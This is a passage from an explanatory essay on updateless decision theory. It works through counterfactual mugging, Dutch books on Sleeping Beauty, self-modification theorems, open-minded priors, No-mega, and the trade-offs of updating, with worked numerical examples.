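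Over a thousand hands, Alice loses about $500 if she shows her low cards and about $250 if she hides them. The saving of about $250 all falls in a regular player's own branch, so hiding is an all-upside policy for her. But *Embedded Agency* specifies a single hand, and Alice has drawn a low card. She loses nothing by showing it and 25 cents by hiding it. Being secretive saves her 75 cents only in the branch where she drew a high card, so the single hand is a mixed-upside case like the mugging.

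Leong doubted that Alice has much reason to hide the card in a single game unless Bob is a powerful predictor. The arithmetic supports this doubt. Suppose Bob works out Alice's policy with probability b and otherwise says one half. Showing low cards saves her 25 cents when the card is low and costs her b × 75 cents on average when it is high, so hiding is the better policy only if b is above one third. In the mugging, paying is the better policy even if the predictor is barely better than chance.

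The same ratio applies to how much Alice cares about the other branch. She should hide the card only if she gives the high-card branch more than a third of the weight of her own, whereas a weight of just over a hundredth is enough to justify paying the mugger. Yet many people find hiding the card natural and paying the mugger strange. Concern for unrealised branches can't explain that pattern, since it would make paying the mugger the easier decision. The pattern more likely arises because people learn to play cards over many hands, where secrecy benefits them overall. The card game illustrates well why policies matter, but it is weaker evidence that a branch matters after the agent has ruled it out.

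### Bets that lose either way

To argue that a pattern of belief or choice is irrational, philosophers commonly describe a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent will accept individually but that together are certain to lose money. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a Dutch book that the philosopher Briggs published in 2010. It is based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

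On Sunday, before the coin is tossed, Beauty can take a bet that wins $(15 + 2ε) if it lands heads and loses $(15 − ε) if it lands tails, where ε is a small sum. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $(20 − ε) if the coin landed heads and wins $(5 + ε) if it landed tails. The table sets ε at $1.

| | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Waking bets | −$19 | +$12 (two bets at $6) |
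| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

For any ε, Beauty loses a total of $(5 − 3ε) whichever way the coin lands. The Sunday bet's expected gain is $1.50, so she takes it. If she is a thirder, she gives tails a probability of ⅔ when she wakes. If she also follows EDT, she assumes that she will make the same choice on both wakings, and values the waking bets at ⅔ × $12 − ⅓ × $19, or about $1.67. She takes those as well and loses $2 whether the coin landed heads or tails. A halfer who follows EDT values the waking bets at −$3.50 and refuses them, as an updateless agent would.

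DiGiovanni answers this as he answers the mugging. If Beauty can commit in advance on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't, he sees no reason for her to turn down the waking bet, because the two bets together are a sure loss only from her Sunday perspective, and she is no longer deciding from that perspective.

The reply fits the mugging better than Beauty's case. Nesov's agent didn't know about the bargain before the coin landed, but Beauty knew on Sunday what she would be offered and what she would do. Declining the Sunday bet wouldn't protect her, because the waking bets alone would lose her $3.50 on average. She loses money because she can't bind herself to refuse the waking bets, not because she is ignorant, and on Sunday she would pay up to $3.50 for someone to stop her from taking them.

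A related case doesn't involve lost memories. The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined an agent that gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50%, and then checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator shows "true". The agent can take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence this is a terrible bet. But suppose the universe contains N copies of the agent with the same choice, and the agent cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N of them have seen "true" and will bet as it does. If it is false, only 0.01N have. An EDT agent that has updated on the calculator's answer computes

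0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N,

and takes the bet. Under the prior, the same policy loses about $4.50N. Christiano's diagnosis was that the agent counts the calculator's answer twice, once when it forms its belief and again when it counts the copies that share its evidence.

DiGiovanni denies that this is double counting. He sees nothing wrong with using both how likely a world is and how many agents in it will act alike, since these are different considerations. But if the agents were offered bets like this on many statements, half of them true, they would almost certainly lose heavily in the world they actually live in. An agent that saw the series coming could commit itself to refusing, as DiGiovanni would advise, but one that never anticipated the next bet would keep losing.

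DiGiovanni also points out that agents can fall for a Dutch book without being thirders. Conitzer found one that works against halfers who follow EDT, in a case where agents make the same decision on different evidence. This undermines the use of Dutch books to choose between theories of self-locating belief. It doesn't affect Dai's rule, which compares whole policies and would never prefer a certain loss to refusing every bet.

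### Agents with no reason to change themselves

An EDT agent that expects to meet the predictor tomorrow will want to alter itself today, before the toss, so that it pays. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* concluded that theories that make an agent want to alter itself are not worth studying, because an AI that could rewrite itself would soon abandon them. Demski hesitated to agree, because nobody knows how to make a fully updateless agent that is also uncertain about mathematics. He thought researchers might have to accept less than full updatelessness or drop the requirement that an agent never want to change its own decision rule.

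Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, set out conditions under which updateless agents meet that demand. They want to know when an AI system would have no motive to remove its own safeguards. In their model, a self-modifying act forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some observation. Every policy that includes such acts has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without them. For example, one robot rewires itself with a soldering iron so that it will pay after tails. Its counterpart makes the same movements with the iron without rewiring itself, and still pays after tails.

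If the world is *fair*, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, then an agent using UDT1.1, which picks the best complete policy, never strictly prefers to modify itself. It could gain just as much by choosing a policy with the same outward behaviour as its modified self. In the mugging, binding itself to pay is worth $4,950 in advance, and so is being an agent that pays. For an EDT agent that can foresee its own refusal, binding itself is worth $4,950 and not doing so is worth nothing.

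Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later decisions left to trust, and a real agent has to work out some of its choices when it comes to them. They therefore turn to Dai's first version, UDT1.0, which picks one response at a time. This version can have a reason to modify itself into an agent that plans its responses together. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, knowing each time which occasion it is. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability below one third to pressing green on the other occasion, it presses red, and may end up with $5 when it could have had $10.

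Demski and colleagues prove that UDT1.0 has no strict preference for self-modification, assuming the agent is never caught in a trap of this kind. By their own account, the result depends too heavily on that assumption. A further theorem replaces it with several narrower assumptions, and requires the agent to know only that its other choices will follow the same rule, not what they will be. But each self-modification may change only one response and may not set off another, and the agent must value its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski's later paper *Communication & Trust* drops the separate class of self-modifications that always succeed, and allows any act some chance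 of disrupting the agent's computation.

All the expected values in these theorems come from the prior, so the theorems show that an updateless agent has no reason, judged by the prior, to change how it decides. An updating agent that has just seen tails has no reason to change either, since by its current beliefs becoming an agent that pays would cost it $100. It wants to change only before the toss. If it then commits itself to whatever it would have wanted to commit to, it becomes what Stastny calls Son of EDT, and has no further reason to change. The demand for stability therefore supports being updateless about problems that still lie ahead, but it gives an agent that first hears of the bargain after tails no new reason to pay.

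*Understanding Trust* also describes when updating leaves an agent no worse off, even by the standard of its prior. The predictor now asks for $10 after tails and offers $100 after heads (the paper swaps the two sides). The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. Suppose that after heads the predictor considers only what the agent would have done given the practice tosses it actually saw. An updateless agent's best policy is then to estimate the bias from those tosses, as anyone else would, and to pay if the probability of tails is below 10/11. After eight practice tosses, all tails, that probability is 9/10 and the agent pays. After ten, it is 11/12 and the agent refuses.

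Suppose instead that the predictor averages over every result the agent might have seen in the practice tosses, and pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. The agent's response to ten tails in a row then affects what it gets after heads in cases where the practice tosses came out differently. The updateless agent pays even after ten tails, because before any tosses the coin was as likely to favour heads as tails.

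## Deciding without a prior commitment

Nesov's agent first hears of the bargain after the coin has landed, so it can't have promised to pay. Leong argued that anyone who wants it to pay must explain why it should act as though it had promised. Acting as if committed makes an agent richer in Newcomb's problem, but Nesov's agent only loses $100 by doing so once the coin has landed tails.

Demski defended paying in a long exchange with Leong that began in December 2019. He based his case on how people should choose between decision rules, not on a promise.

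### Judging a rule from the present

Demski regards decision theory as thinking people do in advance to help them decide later. They should therefore compare decision rules by how much they now expect to gain from following each one. Someone who will meet the predictor next year expects $4,950 from a rule of paying and nothing from a rule of refusing.

One could instead ask which rule the agent will judge best when it has to choose. An EDT agent that asks this will always pick EDT, because EDT already means doing whatever looks best at the time. Demski calls this circular and says a similar argument would support any rule.

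He gives the example of a trip to the grocery store. Someone who learns on the way that the store is closed should go home, but she should have planned all along to go home in that case. It would be strange to plan to go even if the store was closed, and then turn back on learning that it was. Similarly, an updating agent in the mugging wants its later self to pay if the coin lands tails, and then refuses on learning that it has.

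A refuser can answer that the shopper's plan for a closed store has to be good for her when the store is closed, whereas all the value of the plan to pay after tails came from heads. So it isn't strange for the agent to drop that plan once heads is ruled out.

Leong was happy to adopt updateless reasoning for future muggings, and agreed that a conflict between an agent's plans and its acts counts against its decision rule, but didn't find this conclusive. It might persuade someone to pay $100, but perhaps not to let themselves be tortured. Leong thought that paying in a mugging already under way still needed a justification.

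Demski's argument also covers fewer muggings than he suggests. He says that a CDT or EDT agent that judges rules by its present estimates will adopt UDT. A CDT agent will instead adopt Son of CDT, which still refuses to pay a predictor that made its prediction before the agent changed its rule.

Demski also replied that anyone who discusses the mugging is already thinking ahead. Readers of Nesov's story haven't met the predictor, and they know the coin can land either way. If the story left out the heads outcome, it would be about a stranger asking for $100 for no reason. People working out how to handle such cases should therefore choose what is best across both branches.

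Leong answered that we can imagine a mugging in progress as easily as a future one. The story requires only that the coin could have landed heads, and the question was whether an outcome matters if it could have happened but didn't. Leong also thought that in part of the argument, Demski tried to prove the conclusion by definition.

Demski's reply is partly right, because a reader who finds it convincing and resolves to pay is no longer Leong's uncommitted agent. Leong noted that even someone whose mugging was arranged before they were born may have time to make this resolution before learning of the mugging. But this shows only that uncommitted agents may be rare among people who read about decision theory, not what an uncommitted agent should do.

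### One meeting and no practice

Demski's third reply was that an agent with no past isn't a good test of a decision rule. Real agents evolve or are built, and they learn to reason by dealing with many problems. An agent that only ever faced one problem would have had no chance to learn, so Demski thought any behaviour would be reasonable, including refusing to pay. An agent might refuse several muggings before it settled on paying, just as a learner makes mistakes at first. He objected only to an agent that refused forever.

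Leong replied that an agent can learn about muggings without experiencing one, by watching other people or listening to a witness it has reason to trust. And if the agent will only ever face one mugging, Demski seemed to concede that it may refuse. Demski answered that an agent that learns indirectly is still generalising from similar cases, which he expected to work much like practice.

However, what an agent learns from practice depends on how it scores its choices. Suppose it plays 100 rounds, each with a new coin toss. If it compares its total winnings under different policies, it will learn to pay, because always paying earns about $495,000. If it scores each response to "tails" by what happens in the rest of that round, it will learn to refuse, because paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. An agent with long experience of muggings could therefore learn either to pay or to refuse,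 and would still need a reason to prefer one way of scoring to the other.

### Where the four views differ

Leong's challenge affects some readings of the updateless rule more than others. In the table, every agent has heard "tails". "Born into the problem" means the agent came into existence after the toss.

| View | Committed itself before the prediction and the toss | Existed before the toss but never considered the matter | Born into the problem |
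|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-influence reading | Pays | Pays | Pays if its prior gives heads enough weight |
| Commitment reading | Pays | Pays only if an imagined commitment is enough | Pays only if an imagined commitment is enough, and has no earlier self who could have made it |
| Simulation reading | Pays | Pays if it may be the copy | Pays if it may be the copy |
| Refusal view | Pays if it is really bound | Refuses | Refuses |

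An agent that never considered the matter might still have a general disposition that covers it. MacAskill, for example, would judge dispositions as well as acts by what they cause. Schmied argues that this doesn't help if the coin is deterministic and the agent did not foresee the bargain. By the time the agent evaluates the disposition to pay, it knows that heads could never have happened, so the disposition, like the act, looks like a pure loss. Schmied's "great commitment" avoids this by having the agent work out in each new situation what it would have been good to promise. But only an agent that has made the great commitment has this reason to pay, and that agent belongs in the first column.

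The last column is hard even for updateless agents. If an agent's prior already gives tails probability 1, the agent should keep the $100 under Dai's rule, because heads has no weight in the sum. Demski argued that only makers who already knew the result would want to build such an agent. Makers who had not yet learned how the coin fell would prefer an agent that pays. An agent's makers can therefore decide in advance which muggings it will pay in. This explains why many agents born into the problem would pay, but not why one of them should be glad that it does. DiGiovanni could object that a maker's perspective is not his own, as he did about his hypothetical younger self.

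The branch-influence reading doesn't require a maker or an earlier self to have committed the agent in advance. The predictor has worked out what a certain computation returns on the input "tails", and the prediction matches the agent's answer whether the agent settled on it years ago or is thinking about the question for the first time. Demski made a related point to a commenter who thought that a perfectly predictable agent has no choice to make. A person's decision is the end of a long chain that includes evolution, their parents' meeting, their schooling and whatever they have thought about since. A perfect predictor can foresee the whole chain, and Demski sees no special point in it at which the real choosing happens. On this view, a commitment made last year and a decision made now are both steps in that chain.

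This is an advantage over the commitment reading, because an agent that pays for this reason isn't pretending to have made a promise. But the reason establishes only that the agent's answer determines the prediction. The agent must also give the heads branch some weight after seeing tails, and under Dai's rule that weight comes from the prior.

### A prior that perhaps nobody held

Paying is the better choice under the prior of someone who knows about the bargain but not how the coin fell. Carlsmith points out that the agent may never have been in that position. Nesov's agent learns the result of the toss and the terms of the bargain in the same conversation.

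We can still construct the missing state of mind by taking everything the agent knows and removing the result of the toss. One forum commenter who described this method admitted that there is no deep reason to remove the result but keep the bargain. Removing only the result leaves a problem the agent can solve, whereas a fully updateless agent would remove both and have to plan for every bargain that anyone might ever offer.

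Carlsmith also considers rewinding past childhood to before the agent's birth, when it was a "platonic soul" waiting to enter some world. It is unclear whether such a soul would know basic logic, what odds it would give to being born as a square circle, or what it would want. Parfit's hitchhiker should commit to paying the driver if he is choosing from the desert, but from some earlier standpoint he should perhaps commit to refusing the lift, so that his younger self will be less tempted to take foolish trips into the desert.

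A commenter under Carlsmith's essay suggested that people could think through the cases they might face and decide now which commitments they would like to have made, rather than imagine themselves back at an earlier point. This works for future muggings, but someone who already knows that the coin fell tails would conclude, judging from the present, that they should refuse.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues more precisely that an agent should first update on everything that stays the same in the hypothetical case the predictor considers. Suppose a light shows "heads" or "tails" with equal probability before the toss, and the coin then matches the light three times in four. The predictor asks for $1 after tails and pays $2 after heads to an agent that would have paid. An agent that always pays gains 50 cents on average. But when the light shows "tails", paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75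 × $1 = −25 cents. An agent that pays only when the light shows "heads" therefore gains 62.5 cents on average.

This works only if the predictor, when it considers what the agent would do after tails, imagines the light as it really was. If the predictor imagines the light differently, the agent should choose its policy before looking. In Nesov's mugging, the predictor changes only the coin, so the agent should keep everything else it knows, including the fact that it has met this predictor. The principle gives a good reason to rewind to just before the toss and no further, but it doesn't give an agent that refuses to pay a reason to rewind.

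### A predictor that rewards refusal

The choice of prior also determines which other predictors the agent must take into account. One is No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Refusing is the better policy if No-mega's prior probability is above about one third. (The commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* who first worked out this limit gave it as 9/29, or about 0.31, having set the cost of paying at $1,000 instead of $100.)

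In 2020, a forum writer argued that an updateless agent might have to treat Omega and No-mega as equally likely. A policy of paying is then worth ¼ × $10,000 − ¼ × $100 = $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. By the time Omega appears, the coin has also landed tails. The writer argued that if the agent may dismiss No-mega because it sees Omega, it may also dismiss heads because it sees tails.

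One commenter answered that an agent that has met Omega has much more influence over Omega than over No-mega. This doesn't work, because No-mega's payment depends on what the agent would do if it met Omega after tails. The agent's answer to Omega determines both payments, so under Dai's rule both belong in the sum.

The same commenter made a better argument that No-mega should have a lower prior probability, because a description of No-mega has to include Omega's bargain and is therefore longer. Suppose it takes 100 more binary digits, and the prior halves a world's weight for each extra digit. Omega's world then has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of No-mega's, and the agent pays. Someone replying under *Does UDT \*really\* get counter-factually mugged?* likewise argues that an agent with a broad prior would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. As with Matolcsi's example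 of Bigfoot, the length of a description depends on the language, but only a very contrived language would make No-mega simpler than Omega.

Another commenter objected that the writer's method could justify any choice, because one could equally well imagine a being that gives $50,000 to everyone who would pay Omega, or one that rewards any other choice in any other problem. If the agent knows nothing about such beings, the rewards for paying and for refusing should roughly cancel out.

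But they need not cancel exactly, and the agent has only $4,950 at stake. When people say that updateless decision theory pays the mugger, they usually mean that it pays if the prior contains only the two branches in the story. This is reasonable when discussing a thought experiment, but the verdict then depends on an assumption that the agent itself would have to justify.

### Revising the prior

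An agent's prior may also omit a possibility because the agent has never thought of it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a rule for such agents. When an *open-minded* agent conceives of a new possibility, it uses its current judgment to decide what prior probability it should have assigned to that possibility. It then follows the policy that is best under the revised prior. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its old plan.

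This differs from ordinary updating. When an open-minded agent learns that the coin fell tails, it doesn't reduce the probability of heads to zero, because it already knew that the coin could land tails. But if it had never imagined a bargain like Omega's, it adds that bargain to its prior when Omega explains it. If it thinks that it should have treated the coin as fair and rivals like No-mega as unlikely, it pays. The proposal therefore gives an answer for an agent that existed before the toss and never considered the matter. It is less helpful for an agent that already faces the problem when it comes into existence, because that agent has no starting point of its own to revise.

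The main example in *Open-minded updatelessness* is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. A predictor moves first and Alice sees its move. The predictor dares if it foresees that she would then swerve, and swerves if it foresees that she would dare. Suppose Alice gets 2 if only the predictor swerves, 0 if she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is to dare whatever she sees, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve.

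Now suppose the predictor dares. Seeing this, Alice thinks for the first time of a reckless driver who dares no matter what. If the prior probability of such a driver should have been c, a policy of always daring was worth 2 × (1 − c) − 10 × c, which is positive only if c is below one sixth. If Alice decides that c should have been one quarter, she swerves. A closed-minded Alice would dare and crash into the reckless driver.

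But an ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. It foresees that if it dares, she will think of reckless drivers and swerve, so it dares and wins. She could protect herself by ignoring new possibilities whenever considering them would let someone exploit her, but she would then crash into any driver who really was reckless. *Open-minded updatelessness* proves that no rule can always follow the best policy under the revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. It favours following that policy and accepting occasional exploitation.

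The mugging has the same weakness. Someone who wanted to stop an agent from paying Omega could tell it about No-mega. The agent would refuse to pay if it decided that it should have given No-mega a prior probability above one third. The proposal assumes a method for setting priors, so it doesn't specify what that probability should have been.

### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski defends a broader kind of open-mindedness in *In defense of open minded UDT*. In his first example, Omega asks for $100 after a coin lands tails, then asks again every week because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid after tails. Each week's bargain has the same value under the prior as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000. Demski suspects that many people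 who would happily pay the first few times would feel foolish by then.

One commenter was not troubled and thought that even fifty years of daily payments would be a good bet. The payments would cost about $1.8 million after tails, and the prizes after heads would total about $180 million. Because the ratio of cost to prize never changes, paying every week is no less rational than paying once. The example mostly affects people who already had doubts about paying once.

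Demski's second example is about learning. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50% chance each to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards admire agents that update, and reward any agent that would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent on Earth refuses, even though it can see that there are no lizards around, because its choice still affects what the lizards would have given it.

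The lizard example is another version of No-mega, but Demski draws a more general conclusion from it. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it lives in, but such a prior includes many strange worlds, and an updateless agent may keep acting to improve outcomes in them long after it has ruled them out.

A commenter replied that ordinary agents have a similar problem. Someone might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all their life. Demski answered that an updateless agent has this problem as well as the one with the lizards. The apple-avoider might be in the world with the god, whereas the updateless agent on Earth already knows it isn't in Lizard World. When another commenter suggested worlds with opposite incentives would cancel out, Demski admitted that he had overstated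 his case. He still expected that imaginary worlds would often influence an agent with a broad prior more than its own world would.

In the discussion, he gave another example, in which an AI system doesn't know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. It will find out which is true before it acts. A universe full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are valuable, and one full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are. Making whichever turns out to be valuable is worth 95 on average, and making rainbows regardless is worth 50, so even an updateless system will follow the evidence.

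Now suppose that each hypothesis is what Demski calls a "nosy neighbor", meaning that it also assigns value to what the system would have made if the other hypothesis had been true. Following the evidence is still worth 95, but making rainbows regardless is now worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, so the updateless system makes rainbows even after it learns that only puppies are valuable. When a commenter doubted that such hypotheses make sense, Demski replied that a broad prior will contain a lot of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning.

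As one remedy, Demski considers having the agent judge policies by beliefs that lag behind its present ones but eventually include every observation. For example, it might always use the beliefs it held a year ago. After tails, it would pay Omega for about 52 weeks, $5,200 in total, and stop once its year-old beliefs included the toss. Had the coin landed heads, the same policy would have earned it $520,000. He doesn't claim that rational agents must learn this way. Before the toss, the agent would also want to bind itself to keep paying beyond that year, because each extra week adds $4,950 in expected value.

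Another remedy treats the agent's possible selves as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times, based on a single coin toss. In Demski's proposal, the agent chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of its final balance after tails and its final balance after heads. Maximising this product is a standard formula for a fair bargain.

| Times the agent pays | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Product |
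|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses, which fits the feeling that helping the other branch is reasonable up to a point. But Demski acknowledges that the self who saw tails has no motive to bargain, because the self who saw heads has nothing to offer it. He has to imagine that the payments are part of some larger deal between the agent's hypotheses, in which the ones that lose here gain elsewhere.

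Demski argues that a reason that comes from the prior isn't always a good reason. Programmers who gave an updateless AI system human beliefs as its prior would want it to correct that prior if it found that they had described those beliefs wrongly. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. If he is right, whether to pay depends on a standard for good priors, which nobody has yet supplied.

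### The cost of any compromise

In 2024, Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless agents, argued that an agent faces a trade-off however much it updates. For each piece of information, the agent must decide whether to let its later actions depend on it. Using the information lets the agent adapt to the world as it turns out to be, but other agents may exploit the way it adapts. Ignoring the information prevents that exploitation but leaves the agent relying on a prior that may be badly wrong.

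Soto also uses the game of Chicken. A driver who waits to see what the other will do, and then does whatever is best, will never crash. But an opponent who knows this will drive straight every time. A driver who commits to driving straight without looking may scare the opponent into swerving. If both drivers reason this way, each will hurry to commit before learning anything about the other, and they will crash.

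Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no need to fear information, because it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed. But the earlier self still has to decide, before it knows the facts, which of them its later actions should depend on. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use. If that choice depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the agent, and if it doesn't, the agent is just following its prior.

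Soto compares full updatelessness to a risky way of betting. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds and has a 60% chance of winning each time. Staking everything on every bet gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of still having any money after ten bets. Staking a fifth of their money each time gives lower expected wealth but never ends in ruin. Similarly, an agent that relies wholly on its prior may do best on average but badly in most of the worlds it could be in. Soto adds that updating agents might lose most of their resources to exploitation, so it isn't clear which kind of agent would last longer.

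One commenter proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent would pay when Omega uses a coin, but not when Omega uses a digit of π that the agent has calculated. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and warned that other agents might exploit an agent that tried to separate them. The commenter accepted that the rule would sometimes do worse, but thought this was acceptable for the sake of simplicity.

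Demski and Soto later disagreed about how much a compromise can achieve. Soto said that agents can't get both benefits. Demski replied that an agent that meets Omega many times can get part of each by paying on some occasions and refusing on others. With a single offer, the agent can compromise only by paying with some probability. If that probability is one half, and Omega pays out in proportion, the plan is worth $2,475 before the toss, compared with $4,950 for always paying. After tails, it costs the agent $50 on average instead of $100.
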